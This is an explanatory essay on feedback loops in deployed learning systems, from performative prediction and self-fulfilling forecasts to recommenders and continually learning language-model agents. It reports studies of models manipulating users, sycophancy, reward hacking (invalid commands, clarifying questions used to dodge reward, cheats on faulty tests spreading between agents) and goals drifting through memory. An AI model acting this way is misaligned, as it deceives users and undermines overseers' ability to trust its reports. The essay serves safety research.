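
The real text supplies the stable signal, and the feedback strength, λ, stays below 1 as long as there is some real text. If 10% of the text in each round is real, the difference between the model and real text shrinks by 10% per round, so about a tenth of it remains after 22 rounds.

The model can still converge to real text when the share of real text falls towards zero, as long as the share falls slowly enough. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on fall slowly enough, but with shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original error remains for ever.

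Developers often keep old training data and add to it, which slows convergence. If 10% of each addition is real text and the developer discards nothing, the error eventually falls in proportion to t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds. Halving the error then takes about a thousand times as many rounds as the developer has already completed. If the developer instead trains only on the latest model's output and fresh real text, halving the error takes about seven rounds.

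These calculations assume unlimited data and a perfect fit in every round. Under those assumptions, a model trained only on its own output does not change, so Hardt's equation does not capture the sampling losses behind model collapse. A large pool of old data may therefore still help by preserving rare words that a fresh sample would miss. The developer also has to know which text is real. If a tenth of a training set is labelled "human-written" but half of that tenth is model output, only 5% of the set is real text, and errors take about twice as long to fade.

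## Stable outcomes that are still harmful

Retraining settles when a model fits the data its own deployment produces, but those data may describe a situation nobody would have chosen. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) gives a hypothetical example from cancer care. Because palliative radiotherapy has side effects, a hospital wants to give it to fewer patients. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only patients with a good prognosis. This excludes patients with fast-growing tumours, whom the hospital could have helped, because these tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones.

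Suppose half the patients have fast-growing tumours, and radiotherapy raises their survival rate from 20% to 40%. The other half have slow-growing tumours and a survival rate of 70% with or without radiotherapy.

| | Hospital treats everyone | Hospital follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Survival, all patients | 55% | 45% |
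| Chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor (ties count half) | 65% | 75% |

The model ranks patients better after deployment because withholding treatment widens the gap between the two groups. The one warning sign is that the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of these patients now survive. If the hospital retrains the model, the new model predicts 20% and the error disappears. With a treatment threshold of 50%, the new model leads to the same decisions, so it is performatively stable. It passes every accuracy test on current data, but ten more patients in every hundred die within six months.

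A drop in accuracy can also mean that a model is helping patients. If doctors start treating people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those people have one, and the predictions look less accurate. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed outcomes, so it was useless for choosing treatments. To find out whether a model helps, the hospital has to compare patients' outcomes with and without it.

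A loop can also have several stable points, some much worse than others. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes the probability p of a run on a bank. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of this forecast, so the actual probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

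Forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance that the bank will fail are each correct once published. If the newspaper keeps replacing its forecast with the probability that the last one produced, a first forecast of 55% eventually leads to 10%, and a first forecast of 65% leads to 90%. Both final forecasts are correct, but the bank probably survives if the forecast is 10% and probably fails if it is 90%.

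### Fitting the data and changing the data

The newspaper in this example only corrects its errors. A learner can also reduce its loss by changing what it predicts, and the gradient of the loss separates the two effects. Perdomo and colleagues define the *performative risk* as the average loss of a model on the data it produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

The parameters θ appear twice, once in the loss and once in the distribution, so the gradient has two terms. The *fitting term* is the change in loss when θ changes and the data stay fixed. The *steering term* is the change in loss from the shift in the data. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) calls them the non-performative and performative parts of the gradient.

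For the biased coin from the section on when retraining settles down, suppose a developer has deployed a model with parameter φ and evaluates another model, θ, on the resulting data. The average squared error is

¼ − 2(μ + εφ)θ + θ²

Differentiating with respect to θ and then setting φ = θ gives the fitting term, 2θ − 2(μ + εθ). Differentiating with respect to φ gives the steering term, −2εθ. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the values are:

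| θ | Fitting term | Steering term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (ignores feedback) | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.16 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.333 (optimum) | 0.133 | −0.133 | 0 |

Retraining follows only the fitting term, so it stops at θ = 0.25. The sum of the two terms is still negative there, which means a larger θ would lower the performative risk. A learner that follows both terms continues to θ = 0.333.

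The average loss is the coin's variance plus the square of the gap between the forecast and the true frequency. The stable model has no gap. The optimum's overconfidence adds 0.0044 to the loss but reduces the variance by 0.0086, from 0.1875 to 0.1789. A developer who compares the two models by their average loss after deployment will choose the optimum, even though its forecast misstates the odds.

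Several methods deliberately follow both terms. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) estimates the steering term by slightly perturbing the model and measuring how the data respond. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) reports that its algorithm, PerfGD, reaches a lower performative loss than retraining in several examples. *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (2022) notes that the stable model and the optimum can be arbitrarily far apart.

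Steering is not always bad. A collision alarm is meant to make drivers brake, which changes its own data. Steering becomes a problem when the loss omits something people care about, such as whether a user's tastes are still their own.

### Hidden incentives to shift the data

Whether a learner follows the steering term depends on the training method as well as the loss. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson) describes ordinary retraining as having a *stop-gradient*, which treats the outcome as a constant when calculating how to change the prediction. Methods that try different predictions and compare the resulting scores, such as policy gradients and Q-learning, have no stop-gradient, so they reinforce predictions that improve their score by making the outcome easier to predict.

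An outer layer of selection can also bypass the barrier. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with two small "unit tests".

In the first example, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying at the next step. This raises the expected squared error by at least 0.25 now but makes later predictions easier.

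The second is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. The researchers set the agent to value only the current reward, so it should always defect.

Ordinary training passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training without changing the loss or the reward. This method runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that had made their own environment easier scored better and were copied more often. With large populations, the method often failed the tests. Failures were more common when replacements were more frequent.

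Two further experiments separated the causes of cooperation. An outer loop that used REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, to maximise reward summed over several steps also produced cooperation. Q-learning without any outer loop kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even though it too counted only the current reward. Because the agent usually repeats its last move, cooperation mostly follows cooperation and gets a reward of 0, while defection mostly follows defection and gets −½. The learner can therefore estimate that the two moves are about equally good, although defecting always gives more reward at the current step.

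Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner gets the benefit. In the unit tests, this reduced bad behaviour to near the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% with small populations and very frequent replacement. The method assumes that the copies do not influence one another. It also removes the reward for useful long-term investment, such as earning a user's trust.

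Context swapping did not work in a simulated news recommender, where users came to like the topics they saw and stayed if they liked the recommendations. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and a single type of user usually became dominant within a few hundred steps. This extra drift appeared only when accuracy exceeded 60%, so a test on a less accurate recommender would have missed it.

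These experiments used very small learners in environments that the researchers built to contain the incentive. The results show that changing the training method can expose such an incentive, but not how often this happens in real products.

### Later evidence from user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct in repeated rounds. In each round, they collected its conversations with simulated users, labelled them with simulated thumbs up or down, and retrained the model on the labelled conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model had already had safety training.

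In one set of conversations, users asked a chatbot therapist to support desires such as drug use, and rewarded it for agreeing. The chatbot learned to encourage those desires. When only 2% of the users rewarded such answers, it learned to recognise those users and behaved well with the rest. Recognising them may have been easier than in real life, because the researchers had another model write descriptions implying that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

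The therapy conversations lasted one turn, so the chatbot was exploiting preferences that users already had. Another environment tested more directly whether it would steer users. In this environment, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. It thus got better feedback by changing the user's state within a single conversation. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic because they assumed that the harmful choice would improve the ratings.

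The remedies were only partly effective. Mixing safety examples into training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment with real users, in which a platform ran a temporary content-moderation campaign intended to promote social good. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from that behaviour, and engagement remained higher after the campaign ended. The feeds also shifted between content categories, which suggests that the recommender had adapted and that the lasting effect was not just persuasion or novelty. A recommender can turn a brief change in behaviour into a lasting one just by fitting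 its data, without a steering term.

### Predictors that make themselves right

Researchers who study idealised AI systems have discussed a similar problem for an *oracle*, a system that only answers questions. Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (October 2019), for example, is about a powerful prediction machine whose answers affect the world.

John_Maxwell's reply to the story, *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), argued that such a machine would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default, because it would treat itself like any other object in the world. Lukas Finnveden objected that training would favour self-fulfilling predictions if the machine's predictions could affect the data used to score them. Finnveden agreed that a machine trained only on data it could not affect, and then frozen, would probably not make self-fulfilling prophecies.

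Demski answered that a self-fulfilling prediction can emerge without anyone seeking it. If a person often does what the machine predicts, their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. Demski concluded that the machine and the person together carry out an optimisation that neither is aiming for.

Suppose someone eats pasta on 55% of evenings and rice on the rest. The machine predicts the more common dish, and the person follows the prediction half the time and their habit otherwise. They now eat pasta on 77.5% of evenings. If each new share becomes their habit, the share rises to 89% and then 94%. If they had started at 45%, rice would have taken over in the same way. The machine only fits its data, and its accuracy keeps rising.

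Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a better reward could keep such a predictor honest. The usual tool is a *proper scoring rule*, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The key assumption is that the forecaster cannot influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956.

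Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, without this assumption, the forecast with the highest expected score is almost surely dishonest when the effect of forecasts on outcomes varies smoothly and generically, unless that forecast lies at the edge of the possible range. For the quadratic score, its error is at most the strength of the influence times the distance between the forecast and a uniform guess. In the coin example, the error equals this limit. The optimal forecast differs from the true frequency by 0.067, which is 0.2 × 0.333.

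The bank example is worse, because a forecaster who wanted only a good score would push the bank towards collapse. Under the quadratic score, honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected score of 0.82. The highest expected score, 0.892, comes from announcing that a run is certain, which raises its probability to 94.6%.

If there are two possible outcomes and the designer knows a limit on the forecaster's influence, they can design a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as they like. But such a rule rewards accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for a forecast near two-thirds and a few cents for one near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary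 Prediction*, Chan (2022) constructs rules that discourage manipulation in a two-outcome model with audits.

The alternative is to train the predictor with a stop-gradient, so that it corrects its forecast but gets no reward for influencing the outcome. Any forecast this process settles on is honest. Treutlein and Hudson acknowledge that this gives no control over which honest forecast emerges, so the method is safest when there is only one and its consequences are acceptable. The bank example has three honest forecasts. The method also assumes that no outer loop, such as a search over training settings, selects for low long-run loss. They consider it safer still to ask an oracle only about things it cannot influence, but this excludes many questions people would want to ask.

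### Ignoring one path of influence

An agent cannot act without influencing the world, so Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove the reward for influencing the parts of the state they call *delicate*. A part of the state is delicate if designers struggle to specify what it should be and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm, as with users' political beliefs. The agent calculates the reward for each action as if the delicate state evolved the way it would under some default behaviour.

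In one example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10 points. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person stayed where they were, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path. It has no reason to pull them out, because removing an incentive to change something does not create an incentive to protect it.

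Farquhar and colleagues then reran Krueger and colleagues' news recommender, treating users' preferences as the delicate state. Preferences drifted less than under ordinary training, with almost no loss of accuracy. But they still drifted, even when a program chose articles at random, because the simulated users always became more interested in whatever they saw. The method assumes that the delicate state is *stable* in a third sense, meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues say this is hard to prove.

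The designer also needs a causal model of the environment. Beyond a single step, experiments alone generally cannot determine the path-specific effect, so the calculation needs a simulation or further assumptions. The result also depends on the choice of default. In the coin example, if the default is the currently deployed forecast, the method is the same as retraining and settles at 75%. If the default is always a forecast of 50%, the calculation treats the chance of heads as 70%, so the learner forecasts 70%, but the coin then lands heads 74% of the time.

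### Which preferences should judge the outcome?

Calling preferences delicate avoids having to say which preferences are good. But judging where a system settles requires a standard, and the people affected may change their standards along the way. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person's preferences as changing over time and open to influence by an AI system. They point out that adding preferences to the state does not determine which preferences should count.

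In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who would come to believe them. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but once he believes them, he rates each further exposure at +100. Over three steps the total is +100, so a system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will show him the theories. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement implicitly have this objective.

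Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him if he starts as a sceptic, but if he starts as a believer, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories and reinforce his initial views. The numbers alone are not enough to determine whether changing his preferences is harmful, because the same numbers could describe a reluctant reader who comes to love difficult novels, and many people would welcome that influence.

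Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. Each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that, in many settings, the only acceptable action is to do nothing. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) considers using the preferences a person would have if they were better informed. This works when someone changes their mind because they learn a fact, but not when their informed preferences change.

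A more modest approach limits the influence without deciding which preferences are right. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a cap on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under a baseline policy. In the opinion model from the first section, a user starts at 0.52 and each recommendation moves them a tenth of the way towards 1. If the baseline is no recommendations and the cap is 0.1, the platform can make two recommendations, bringing the user to 0.61, before it has to show something else.

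This cap requires the platform to measure preferences directly, which it cannot do from clicks. It would also block some changes that the user would later welcome. The cap also depends on the baseline, and *Constructive Alignment* notes that the right baseline varies with culture and a person's stage of development. If a platform chose its existing recommender as the baseline, that recommender's measured influence would be zero, even for a user it had moved from 0.52 to 0.98.

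## Language models and agents that learn in use

Like a recommender, a chatbot can shift its users' preferences, and it has more places to store what it learns from those users. Training sets a language model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The *context window* holds the text the model is working from, including the conversation so far. Many products also save notes that remain after a conversation ends. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish learning in the context, in an outside store and in the weights. One system can use all three. The developer adds a fourth loop by collecting feedback on one version and training the next on it.

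*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes learning as a rule that updates the weights and stored material using their current values and new experience. In the two equations from the first section, the weights are the parameters θ, while the context and notes belong to the state x. An agent with frozen weights therefore has a learning rate of zero but can still learn, because its memory changes. A release test that begins every question with an empty memory covers only one starting state.

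The state also includes users, other agents, the pipeline that selects training data, and anything the agent has altered. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tests agents whose earlier actions in a web app change the next task they face. Agents that learned from experience, by editing a written playbook or changing their weights, did better than those that did not, but success still fell as the chain of tasks grew longer.

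### Four loops and their speeds

| Where learning happens | How often it changes | What it learns from | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Every turn, until the session ends | The user's replies, the results of actions | Chatbots and agents generally |
| Stored notes and skills | During or after a session | Corrections, the agent's own conclusions, other agents' records | ChatGPT, Claude Cowork, Codex |
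| Weights, from live traffic | About every two to five hours | Whether users keep or reject the model's work | Cursor's Tab and Composer |
| Weights, in the developer's retraining | Every few weeks or months | Ratings, example answers, text that may include earlier models' output | GPT-4o, with five major updates in its first year |

The first two loops are now ordinary product features. In October 2026, *Continual Learning Exam* named Claude Cowork and Codex as current systems in which agents choose, within set workflows, what to keep and reuse. Weights that change while a model serves users are much rarer. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* stated that this had not yet happened at scale for frontier models, and in May Pacchiardi and colleagues still described it as a research topic. The code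 editor company Cursor comes closest. It trains on live use and releases new weights several times a day, but the weights stay fixed between releases.

### Learning with frozen weights

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested whether the feedback an agent gets in ordinary work is enough to learn from. Their agent serves simulated bank customers and can search about 700 policy documents. After each conversation, it saves one rule of the form "when this happens, do that" in a store it can search later. In one condition, the agent is told only whether it succeeded. In another, it also receives the correct sequence of actions after each failure. Each of the 97 tasks comes up four times.

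With Mistral Large, the average success rate was 6.4% without memory, 10.3% with verdicts alone and 17.0% with corrections. Corrections also raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. Almost all the gains came on repeated tasks. On first attempts, agents with memory did about as well as agents without it, even though the memory store already held lessons from many other tasks.

The agent learned more from corrections than from verdicts, but it retained less of what it learned from them. After solving a task, it succeeded again on the next attempt 88% of the time when it had learned from verdicts and 65% of the time when it had learned from corrections. One model's memory also worked for another. Mistral Large reached 28.9% when it read Sonnet's memory store, and a wrong lesson could presumably spread the same way.

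The feedback in this experiment was always correct, and the customers did not change in response to how the agent had treated them. The experiment therefore tests learning, but not the coupled system of agent and customers. The researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested.

In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the tasks over time instead of repeating them. They gave Gemini 3.6 Flash blocks of 50 tasks, such as database queries followed by customer requests, without announcing when the type of task changed. Three methods let the agent rewrite its own instructions or memory. The table shows the average gain on each type of task at the end of its block, and the average loss while the agent learned other types, both in percentage points.

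| Method | What it changes | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | Adds lessons to a store and retrieves the most similar one | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| GEPA | Rewrites a shared section of the instructions | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| Meta-Harness | Edits instructions, memory files and control code | 2.2 | 2.1 |

The worst forgetting occurred when similar requests needed opposite responses. In one block, users left out necessary details, and GEPA taught the agent to ask for them, which raised its accuracy on such requests by 15.5 points. In the next block, users supplied every detail and the agent was penalised for asking questions, so GEPA rewrote the instructions to tell it to act at once. The share of incomplete requests on which the agent asked a question then fell from 30% to 11%, and it lost 13 of the 15.5 points it had gained.

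Adaptive controllers fail in a similar way without persistent excitation. Requests that contain every detail give no information about what to do when one is missing, so nothing in the second block corrected the rewritten rule. ReasoningBank, which stores separate lessons, did not solve the problem either. The two kinds of request were worded so similarly that, by the end, it retrieved a lesson from the wrong kind for 52% of the incomplete requests.

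### Confined weights and unconfined behaviour

*In-Cell Learning* changes the weights, but proves that they stay inside a fixed set. Some released models store each weight as one of 16 codes, together with a scale shared by a block of weights. Rounding sends a whole interval of values to the same code. The method moves each weight only within its own interval:

new weight = released weight + M tanh(z)

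Here M is the distance from the released weight to the nearer edge of the interval, minus a small margin, and training adjusts z. Since tanh always lies strictly between −1 and 1, no training step can push the weight outside the interval.

The proof shows that rounding the new weights with the original scales gives back the released codes exactly, provided the scales stay frozen and the computer stores the weights precisely enough. The researchers also checked every weight after training, on models with up to 24 billion constrained weights. In each of two long runs, one weight out of 1.4 billion left its interval, both times at the sixth consecutive update.

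An operator can therefore always recover the tested file by discarding the update. The proof does not cover the model's behaviour while the update is in place, and the paper does not claim that the original safety tests still apply.

Small changes to many weights can add up to a large change in behaviour. Suppose a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of 4,096 inputs, each of size 1, and every weight changes by 0.01. If the changes are up or down at random, they mostly cancel, and the sum typically changes by about 0.6. If training makes every change push the sum in the same direction, it changes by about 41.

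The paper's measurements fit this picture. Random moves that used a quarter of the available room barely affected the model's predictions of ordinary text. But models learned 83–99% of a collection of new facts through trained moves, so these moves did change what the models did. In one sequence of updates, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell by 8.2 points after only the first task. In another run, the researchers moved the weights of a failed update back inside their intervals, but the model remained useless.

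Projection had the same weakness in adaptive control, where the allowed region could contain settings that destabilise the system. A region small enough to prevent any change in behaviour would also prevent learning.

### Feedback from users and live traffic

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how user feedback helped make a widely used model worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Training used several reward signals to score the model's answers, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

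Each change had looked beneficial on its own, just as each matrix in the first section was stable on its own. The combined model did well in offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model. After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's instructions and then restored the previous version.

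The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault, because it measured approval and the fault was excessive approval-seeking. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how interactions develop over time. OpenAI intervened after one update, so the case does not show a runaway loop. It also does not isolate the effect of the ratings, which OpenAI lists among several possible causes.

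Cursor's loop is much faster. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If users would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

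0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to show nothing when p is below 25%. Releasing a version and collecting data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the old rate was 25%, users accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions and rejected 75. In the same situations, the new model would make 79 suggestions, and users would accept 25 and reject 54. Training removed many interruptions but almost no useful suggestions. But acceptance also depends on the user. If programmers get into the habit of accepting suggestions, p rises even when quality does not, and the model will show more suggestions.

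Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours, after checking it for significant regressions. In a randomised comparison, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.3% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%.

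Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Without a fix, the model would have made edits far less often. Cursor fixed both problems by changing the reward calculation.

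Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are less likely than a benchmark to let cheating pass, so each attempt to cheat shows engineers a problem to fix. This works when the cheating annoys users or changes something engineers monitor, as when the edit rate fell. It would not have worked for GPT-4o's flattery, which the trial users liked.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also change one another's behaviour while all their weights stay fixed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. They were instructed not to write code just to pass this test, but they could report it or submit correct code anyway.

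Among agents using the model gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when working alone. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' earlier work. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some agents cheated even when the record was empty. Among single agents told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents not told this.

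We can use these results to estimate the strength of the feedback. With gpt-4.1, 9% of agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheats, and 86% did when it contained one. Suppose each agent sees one teammate's work from the previous round, and the system accepts every cheat. If a share p of agents cheated in the last round, the share in the next round is

0.09 + 0.77p

This has the same form as the forecast equation in the section on slow learning, with a feedback strength of 0.77. The cheating rate settles at 0.09/0.23, or 39%, although a test with no cheats in the record would measure 9%. The same calculation raises the rate from 17% to 29% for gpt-5.6-terra and from 44% to 92% for gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another 2026 study found that an earlier Claude model copied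 cheats more often than an OpenAI model, so such rankings may depend on the set-up.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw unlabelled previous work from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Since only six agents could see the planted cheat at first, most of the early cheating probably had another cause. In a separate experiment, seeing six teammates' honest code fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%.

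Cheating spread even when an AI reviewer caught it, because other agents could still read and copy the cheats. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked better, holding cheating in the networks to 12% instead of 30%.

These experiments used one kind of task, which honest code could not pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The effect did not carry over when the networks moved to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

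### Forecasting behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluators should study how a learning system's behaviour changes, as well as how it behaves at release. They describe behaviour with a *profile* of what the system can do and tends to do. Evaluators would run many copies through long sequences of simulated users and tasks, pausing the learning at intervals to test each copy. They would then use the results to train a monitor that forecasts how a deployed copy's profile will change.

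Stephanie Chan points out in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that if a model keeps learning while evaluators test it repeatedly, it learns from the tests and may adapt to them. Pausing the learning during tests also addresses this problem.

Pacchiardi and colleagues use ideas from dynamical systems to describe two possible limits on forecasting. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. Suppose the difference between two copies of a learning system doubles every ten sessions. If evaluators know a copy's state to one part in a thousand, their forecast fails after about 100 sessions. Knowing the state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only another 100 sessions.

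The other limit is that a system may have several *attractors*, patterns of behaviour that different histories lead to. If 1% of user histories lead to a harmful pattern, 100 simulated histories have a 37% chance of including none of them, yet a service with a million users would have about 10,000 such cases. If 300 simulated histories included no harmful case, it would be reasonable to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% for users like the simulated ones. But an attacker can deliberately choose an unusual history.

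It takes only one pair of diverging copies to demonstrate chaos and one harmful history to reveal another attractor, but ruling either out would require knowing every possible state. Researchers have yet to establish empirically how often real language-model systems have these problems.

Developers could also design systems that are easier to forecast. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest update rules that are contractions, so that two copies given the same new experience become more alike. But these rules also gradually erase earlier learning, including anything useful the copies had learned about their different users. If each session keeps 90% of the difference between two copies, only about a tenth of it remains after 22 sessions. Leakage in adaptive controllers had a similar drawback.

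### How goals could change after release

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes three ways an agent's goals could change after release. The first is that the developer no longer chooses the training data. Developers can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour before release, but an agent that learns on the job may be rewarded for sales or engagement. In an example from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, users object when a model refuses their requests. Most of them have a legitimate reason for asking, so a model that learns from their satisfaction gradually refuses less often, including when the reason is not legitimate.

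In the second route, an agent reflects on its values and replaces several of them with a simpler, broader one. For example, an agent that is supposed to be helpful, harmless and honest may find that these aims conflict, and decide to put one above the others. If the agent has memory, that conclusion can affect everything it does later instead of disappearing at the end of the session. This route rests on argument more than evidence, and according to the post, several researchers disagree about whether agents will reflect on their goals in this way.

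The third is the spread of aims through shared memory. An agent that wants to influence future copies has a reason to leave them notes that pass on the same aim, so such aims may spread more easily than others. Vaid's results only partly support this. New agents that inherited only the notes of an agent that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat in 39% of cases, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem had an empty record. The agents readily copied a visible shortcut, but little of the tendency to cheat passed through the notes.

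According to the post, all three risks are much more severe when updates are unlimited and unreadable. Text memories are easier to inspect and delete, but also easier for an agent to copy. In-cell updates have a fixed limit on each weight, but nobody can read them as text. Continual learning could also improve safety, because developers could correct a fault soon after it appeared and readable memories would give monitors more to check.

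### Testing the classical assumptions

Adaptive control assumes that the designer knows the form of the system's equations. A developer knows exactly how a language model computes its output, but nobody has equations for its users, which rules out a Lyapunov proof for the whole coupled system. Claims about the update alone are still possible, because they hold regardless of how users react. Two examples, the in-cell proof and a limit on the length of a memory file, bound what the system stores but not its behaviour.

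A safety filter needs a measurable safe set. An operator can measure whether an agent stays within a spending limit or edits only permitted files, and a filter can enforce such rules whatever the agent has learned. Operators have no comparable way to measure honesty, or whether a user has become too dependent on a chatbot. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that the formal models behind shielding do not transfer cleanly to general-purpose systems. The guarantee therefore covers only particular actions that software can check.

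The training objective is also not convex in a language model's weights, as with the smaller networks in performative prediction, and edits to a text memory have no gradient. Measuring the distance between models by their predictions helped with squared error, but it does not help with a reward for accepted suggestions. For fixed users, that reward is linear in the probabilities of the model's actions, so it has no curvature, and even weak feedback could make full retraining jump between extremes. A penalty for moving away from an earlier model restores some curvature in the probabilities, but not in the weights. Developers can still compare two versions on the same traffic, even if they don't know whether either is close to a stable point.

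The convergence theorem also requires *small sensitivity* for every model that retraining might produce. In Vaid's experiments, a single sentence or a single accepted cheat changed agents' behaviour drastically, so there is no reason to expect sensitivity to stay below a small general limit. Randomised experiments can still measure the effect of one particular change. For example, the feedback strength of 0.77 applies only to gpt-4.1 on one kind of task, with one teammate's work visible.

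Whether updates are slow depends on which user reaction they are compared with. Composer's users typically respond to an edit within an hour, so a five-hour update cycle leaves time to observe whether they keep it. If programmers gradually stop checking the code, that change could take months, and Cursor could release more than 100 versions in a single month. Averaging may then describe how often users accept edits from a given version, but not how their habits change along with the model. To measure that slower change, an operator has to keep some users on one version long enough to see it.

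## Deciding how a deployed system may update

Nobody can yet prove that a language model will stay safe while it learns from its users. An operator therefore has to choose how much learning to allow, and each choice supports a different safety claim.

| Arrangement | Safety claim it permits | Evidence the claim needs | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | The model in use is the one that passed the tests | Release tests, and checks that current use still resembles them | Known faults stay, and knowledge goes out of date | The world changes, partly because of the model |
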